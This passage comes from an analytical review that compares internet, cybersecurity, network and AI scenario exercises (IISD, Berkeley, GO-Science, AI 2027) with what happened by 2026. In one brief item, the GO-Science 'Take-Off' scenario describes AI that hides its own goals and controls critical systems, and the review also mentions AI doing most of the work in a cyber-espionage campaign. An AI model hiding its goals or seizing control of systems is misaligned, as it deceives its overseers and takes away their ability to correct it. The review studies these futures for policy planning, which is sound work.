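In January 2009 the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a Canadian think tank, published a set of scenarios that was less open to this problem because it was more detailed. In *Mapping the Future of the Internet onto Global Scenarios*, Creech, Andjelkovic and colleagues (2009) started from existing global scenarios and asked what the internet would be like in each. Across three workshops in Canada and India, more than 85 specialists considered five uncertainties: content and services, infrastructure, decision-making, security, and the environmental footprint.

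The worlds came from a set of six by the Global Scenario Group. The institute dropped one, a general breakdown of society, because it held the least promise for sustainability, though that does not make a breakdown unlikely. It dropped another, a return to local economies, as improbable.

| Storyline | Roughly true by 2026 | Not true by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy Reform: strong governments steer the market | Large data centres do much of the work that home computers used to do | Everyone has basic access; nobody worries about dominant firms |
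| Unregulated Market: governments leave companies alone | Companies trade personal data and internet addresses; a few firms dominate | Copyright and competition law disappear; the digital divide widens |
| VIPnet: elites retreat behind walls | Almost nothing | Only a small elite has internet access |
| Internet Commons: citizens and governments share the network | Wireless networks reach almost everyone; advertising pays for free services | People control their own online identities; the internet has no environmental footprint |

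The storylines do not share a common date, and Internet Commons runs to 2050, so some of its claims may still come true. VIPnet is unlikely to come true, because even in low-income countries 32% of people used the internet in 2026.

The best forecast in the set is about internet addresses. IPv4 allows about 4.3 billion of them, which is fewer than the number of people now online, and its successor, IPv6, allows far more. In the Unregulated Market scenario, business pressure leads to a market in IPv4 addresses once the free supply runs out. Early adopters hold most of the addresses, and latecomers have to buy them. This market delays IPv6, so developing countries build a parallel IPv6 internet that connects poorly with the old one. IPv6 eventually replaces IPv4 everywhere.

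The first half of the forecast happened. Organisations with spare addresses sell them, and APNIC Labs' *IPv4 Address Markets* shows the price doubling in 2021, from about $27 an address to about $55. The parallel internet did not appear, because operators found ways to let many devices share one public address and to translate between IPv4 and IPv6. The last step, the move to IPv6, is unfinished, with about half of Google's users now connecting over it. Address registries were already debating sales in 2008, so the workshops did not have to invent the idea. But the forecast is worth more than another sign that big firms dominate, because it gives a mechanism and a sequence that events could have contradicted at every step.

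In their other storylines, the specialists imagined the move to IPv6 as smooth or unnecessary, so the institute's set held three different futures for it. A network operator in a developing country could have used them to decide how many IPv4 addresses to acquire while they were still available.

### Cybersecurity Futures 2025

In 2018 the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, and CNA, an American research organisation, wrote four scenarios for 2025. *Cybersecurity futures 2025* (Merrill and Weber, 2025) looks back on them with unusual frankness, though Merrill and Weber are insiders who both work at Berkeley.

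- **Quantum Leap:** Governments try to stop the spread of quantum computers and fail, and criminals obtain them.
- **The New Wiggle Room:** Precise data about everyone removes the useful vagueness of social life, so people adopt several changing digital identities.
- **Barlow's Revenge:** After catastrophic security failures, some governments leave the internet to big technology firms, and others turn it into a tool of the state.
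- **Trust Us:** After insecurity nearly destroys the internet economy, companies hand security to SafetyNet, an AI system that watches everything and repairs flaws as they appear.

None of the four scenarios came true as a whole. Two begin with a security disaster that hadn't happened by 2025, and by then no criminal had a quantum computer able to break encryption.

Merrill and Weber mostly grade the scenarios' themes instead of their stories, which gives a more favorable result. They credit the scenarios with foreseeing that technology would advance in sudden jumps, as generative AI did after 2022, and that governments would treat chips and AI as national assets. The first prediction would be hard to get wrong over any seven years. The second is a real success, since the main American export controls on advanced chips came in 2022, although the trade war between the United States and China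 had begun in 2018.

They are harder on themselves about ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until someone pays. They call it an "ironic and unacceptable miss", which they attribute to concentrating on technology instead of on how criminals organise their business. Ransomware grew because gangs began renting their tools to other criminals. The miss is stranger because the WannaCry ransomware attack had disrupted British hospitals in 2017, the year before the scenarios.

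Merrill and Weber say they couldn't have foreseen the pandemic or attacks that reach victims through their suppliers, such as the SolarWinds break-in of 2020. But a scan of the previous year's news or of public risk lists would have turned up both, along with ransomware. In June 2017 the NotPetya attack spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and cost companies around the world billions of dollars, and governments had listed pandemics as a leading risk for years.

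For 2030, they offer three tensions to watch instead of scenarios: national control versus systems that work together, performance versus transparency, and human judgement versus automation. Both sides of each tension will certainly exist in 2030, so a later review will almost inevitably find some of both.

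## Scenarios for AI-enabled services and their early results

Cisco's 2010 scenarios allowed for a technical breakthrough without describing one. Planners who write about AI services have to describe what the software might be able to do, because its capability is a critical uncertainty, alongside familiar ones such as ownership and public trust. AI developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, whereas engineers set a mobile network's targets years before its launch and the doubt is mostly about who will want the service.

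AI scenarios also have shorter horizons. The 6G group at Oulu wrote in 2020 about 2030–2035, and American transport planners looked 30 years ahead. The two best-known AI exercises covered about seven years and under three years. Even so, AI scenarios become outdated quickly. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote its first set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026, more than three years before the end of the period it covered.

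### Five British futures for 2030

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) are about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. GO-Science prepared them quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and warned that parts might soon become dated. It built them from five critical uncertainties:

- **Capability:** what AI systems can do, and how fast they improve.
- **Ownership, access and constraints:** who controls the systems, who can use them and what limits their supply.
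- **Safety:** whether developers can make systems that behave as intended.
- **Level and distribution of use:** how much people and businesses use AI, and for what.
- **Geopolitical context:** whether countries cooperate or come into conflict.

GO-Science scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on every uncertainty.

| Scenario | What happens | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
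|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Developers release very capable but erratic open-source models, and misuse and accidents do serious harm | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Tech firms' narrow systems automate jobs, and the public turns against them | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Many owners, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems, and tools for malicious use multiply | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
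| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Very capable systems spread rapidly, and one may be too general for anyone to test fully | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | AI improves more slowly than many expected, and investors look elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which replaced this set, explains how the analysts chose the five scenarios. They took two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty, which gave 32 combinations, and used morphological analysis to cut these to 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

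Every scenario scores either 1 or 5 for access and no higher than 3 for cooperation, so the set leaves out futures with intermediate access or close cooperation between governments. GO-Science also deliberately left out mostly favourable futures. It assumed no new British policy, as Wireless 2030 did, and most of the experts thought a good outcome would need new policy.

### One story told month by month

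Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded a small research group called the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027* with four co-authors in April 2025. It takes the opposite approach by telling a single story, with two alternative endings, about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In mid-2025, AI agents order food and fill in spreadsheets but bungle many tasks. By the end of that year, OpenBrain has a model especially good at helping with AI research. In 2027, AI takes over the company's coding, which leads within months to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. Dated forecasts of revenue, computing power, test scores and coding speed support the story.

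Some of the authority of *AI 2027* came from an essay Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, "What 2026 Looks Like". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that the essay could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". Kokotajlo has also evaluated it himself, in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Alexander isn't a neutral judge either, because he helped write *AI 2027*. People also remember a forecaster whose essay held up and forget the many whose essays didn't.

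A single story with dates is much easier to check than a set of alternative scenarios. A reader could tell within months whether *AI 2027* was going wrong and in what respect. GO-Science's scenarios have no probabilities and few dates, so little that happens before 2030 can contradict them.

AI 2027 follows one path, so it gives little help to an official who wants a policy that works in several futures. In the scenario, AI surpasses human coders in March 2027, but co-author Eli Lifland's median estimate at the time was 2030, a difference that readers of a vivid story easily miss.

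### How the British scenarios look so far

Most of the evidence in this table comes from GO-Science's own 2026 review.

| Uncertainty | Evidence by 2026 | Which 2023 scenarios fit |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The length of software tasks that leading models complete about half the time rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026 | The three that scored 4 or 5 |
| Access | A few companies lead, but downloadable models match theirs about three months later | None, because reality lies between 1 and 5 |
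| Safety | Anthropic reported a Chinese cyber-espionage campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work; nobody has a method that reliably keeps models to their operators' intentions | Unpredictable Advanced AI and AI "Wild West" |
| Use | ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, but only about one in four UK firms use AI | Knife's Edge for individuals, lower scores for firms |
| Cooperation | The US and China compete, and international rules are fragmented | All five |

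Events have almost ruled out the AI Disappoints scenario. GO-Science now considers AI unlikely to "conclusively disappoint", and in its new slow scenario AI still writes nearly all code by 2030. There is less evidence on the AI Disrupts the Workforce scenario. Hiring has slowed more in entry-level and AI-exposed jobs, but GO-Science found little robust evidence that AI is the cause.

Knife's Edge matches events most closely overall, because very capable general systems have spread fast and testers struggle to evaluate them. But in that scenario safety is high and no models are widely available, and events look closer to Unpredictable Advanced AI on both points. GO-Science has since merged the two scenarios because they overlapped.

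As with the internet scenarios, this mixture is weak evidence of foresight, and GO-Science expected the real future to contain elements of every scenario. The set's clearest contribution was to present capable open models as a serious possibility in 2023 and describe the misuse that would follow, which would have given a ministry using the scenarios a reason to prepare.

### How *AI 2027* has been doing

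Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, grade the story by pace. If the story reaches a milestone after 13 months and the world takes 20, the pace is 65%. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they put the overall pace for the 2025 numerical predictions at roughly 65% and judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to about 70–90%.

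| Claim in the story | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Agents impress people in 2025 but are unreliable and struggle to win wide use | Broadly right; coding agents may have been a little more reliable |
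| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months |
| AI automates much of the coding at AI companies in early 2026 | The authors call this section "very on-point" |
| China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and puts computing power first | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | About four months on one index |
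| The leading company can keep out criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees | Not yet |
| AI becomes much more prominent in public opinion | No progress in the survey the authors chose; their largest error |

The scenario predicted that models' SWE-bench scores would rise 13 points, from 72% to 85%. They rose 2.5 points, to 74.5%, which is about a fifth of the predicted gain.

The authors graded their own work, but they published every number, and in February they chose the harsher way of averaging. They averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging the predictions individually would have given a mean pace of 75%. The August figure needs more caution because, before calculating it, the authors dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Some of the apparent improvement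 may come from dropping these predictions.

Measuring pace also assumes that events follow the scenario's path and differ only in speed. If a country never merges its AI projects, the scenario is wrong about that event, not just early. Such an error matters because the later chapters depend on a race between the United States and China, yet it doesn't lower the headline percentage.

The story depends mainly on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the work of AI developers. Nobody can yet measure it to within a factor of three. For coding alone, estimates in 2026 ranged from 1.04–1.2 in a study by the research group METR to 4 in a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR thinks its figure is too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to join an experiment that might require them to work without it. Anthropic's staff probably exaggerated. Kokotajlo estimates 2.

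Outside assessments are less formal. Participants in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts asked why the authors' grade for uplift was only 17%. One author replied that they had mostly changed their minds about how much AI was already helping in April 2025. That is reasonable, but it means the grade partly reflects a corrected estimate of the starting point.

Readers of the February grading were divided. One, who had reviewed the story in November 2025, said he would have put it at 75–80%. Another asked how the graders could assess the top company's lead without naming the company, and objected that they had counted a prediction of "frequent" updates as correct without defining "frequent".

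### Who guessed too low

The economic and technical parts of *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster change than occurred. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI and concluded that most other people had underestimated it. Because these predictions were forecasts rather than scenarios, Todd could say who was wrong, in which direction and by how much.

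Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events, were among the furthest off, as was the general public. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still guessed too low.

Todd, a writer on AI who is more bullish than most, also underestimated its progress by a wide margin. In March 2025 he estimated that, if the trend continued, models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

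Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months arrived in six to 18 months. He considers that a small error, but the delay could cause problems for a ministry that had budgeted for the earlier date.

Todd has an interest in this result, because critics had accused him of falling for company hype in his 2025 article. The pattern also depends on the period and the measure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey covering 2025 alone. Its median forecasts were close on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, but about 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a familiar test, but the outcome was 81%. Their revenue forecast was about half the true figure.

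Todd's revenue count can also be compared with *AI 2027*, in which the leading company earns $55 billion a year by the end of 2026. If two companies together earned $100 billion a year as of July, the larger one earned at least $50 billion five months before that date.

These errors matter to scenario planners because they rely on experts to say which futures are plausible. If experts' estimates are too low, the top of a capability axis will be too low as well, and careful combining won't correct it. GO-Science raised the whole scale in its update, so scores in the old and new sets can't be compared. A capability score of 1 now describes AI substantially better than the systems of 2026. The Wild West scenario scored 3 on capability and its successor scores 1, even though the successor's AI is more advanced than anything that existed in 2023.

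### AI in the network scenarios

The network scenarios written before ChatGPT mostly treated AI as part of the network. Yrjölä and colleagues at Oulu expected it to shape the radio link, manage services and run "digital twins", which are virtual copies of physical things. None of the six uncertainties behind their 12 scenarios was about how capable AI would become or whether people would talk to it.

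One business scenario, Over-the-top, has held up fairly well. The Oulu participants rated it among the most probable. In it, internet companies give away mobile data and win customers without owning a network. OpenAI also won hundreds of millions of customers without owning a network, but it didn't need to give away mobile data. The operators kept their subscribers, and OpenAI took a different part of customers' attention and money.

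Wireless 2030, by UK government analysts, listed 63 drivers, none of them for AI itself, and estimated data demand for 14 uses of wireless networks. Three of the uses involved virtual reality, three were kinds of connected transport, and others included smart grids, surveillance and remote monitoring of patients. None was a chatbot or AI assistant.

The omission has done little harm to the forecast of network load so far, because a conversation with AI uses very little data. It matters more for the analysts' other question of how demand would shape public services. They pictured healthcare over wireless networks as monitoring and remote procedures. Since then, more and more people have started asking AI for medical guidance, which requires no new hospital equipment or decision by a health minister.

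Chatbots also contradicted the Wireless 2030 grid's assumption that advanced services and advanced networks arrive together. The grid puts both on one innovation axis, so in its two slow-innovation scenarios the country relies on 4G and new services disappoint. But ChatGPT gained 100 million weekly users within a year on existing networks, and that number then doubled about every seven months. A country could have the network of the Slow Progress scenario and the habits of the Seamless Citizen scenario, a combination the grid doesn't include.

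AI agents, which act for people as well as answering them, are at an earlier stage. The UK's AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI systems to outside services. It found that, between December 2024 and July 2025, new finance tools increasingly let an AI transfer assets or trade on its own. This is a step towards the agent that bargained for Maria in the European stories of 2001. Neither the 6G scenarios nor Wireless 2030 addresses who is responsible when such an agent makes a bad deal.

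### Newer scenarios that start from AI services

GO-Science's 2026 set is the fullest example. The analysts kept the 2023 method and rewrote the evidence through desk research, workshops and peer review, working with the AI Security Institute and the digital ministry. They made job losses a sixth uncertainty, separate from adoption, so that a scenario could have widespread AI without mass unemployment. The five futures follow three paths for capability:

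- **Progress slows:** in Slow Burn, firms use AI cautiously and few people lose their jobs. In Open Frontier, cheap downloadable models spread widely, and so do cyberattacks.
- **Progress continues:** in Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, AI replaces many office workers and most of the profits go abroad.
- **Progress takes off:** in Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost everything, hides its own goals and controls critical systems.

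GO-Science added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities. The updated set still has no scenario that combines very capable AI with low adoption, although GO-Science acknowledges that this could happen if laws, costs or habits hold organisations back. Unpredictable Advanced AI came close in 2023, with a 5 for capability and a 2 for use, but the update removed it. The omission is awkward because in 2026 firms were using only a fraction of what AI could already do.

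Other groups have built scenarios less formally. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, combined morphological analysis and Delphi-style expert groups with its own rules of thumb. It described the result as a record of its choices, not a method others could necessarily repeat. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a workshop that a Canadian think tank held with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

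The AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The group calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of", which makes it closer to a normative scenario than to a forecast.

Recent work on networks also assumes a role for AI, but mostly as part of the network's technology. In *Towards Human-Centric and Sustainable 6G Services* (2025), fortiss, a research institute in Munich, expects the first 6G standards to build AI into the network's core. It presents only its own vision, with no alternative futures. Ericsson does offer two cases for AI traffic, but they differ only in how much data AI adds.

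The two kinds of work therefore hardly overlap. In GO-Science's new scenarios, the scarce infrastructure is computing power and electricity, while the network visions include little about how AI will affect jobs or trust. Neither describes a village with poor network coverage where the council has replaced its offices with an AI agent. Slow Progress, written before anyone had such an agent, comes closest, because the people in it who opt out of digital life can't reach key services.
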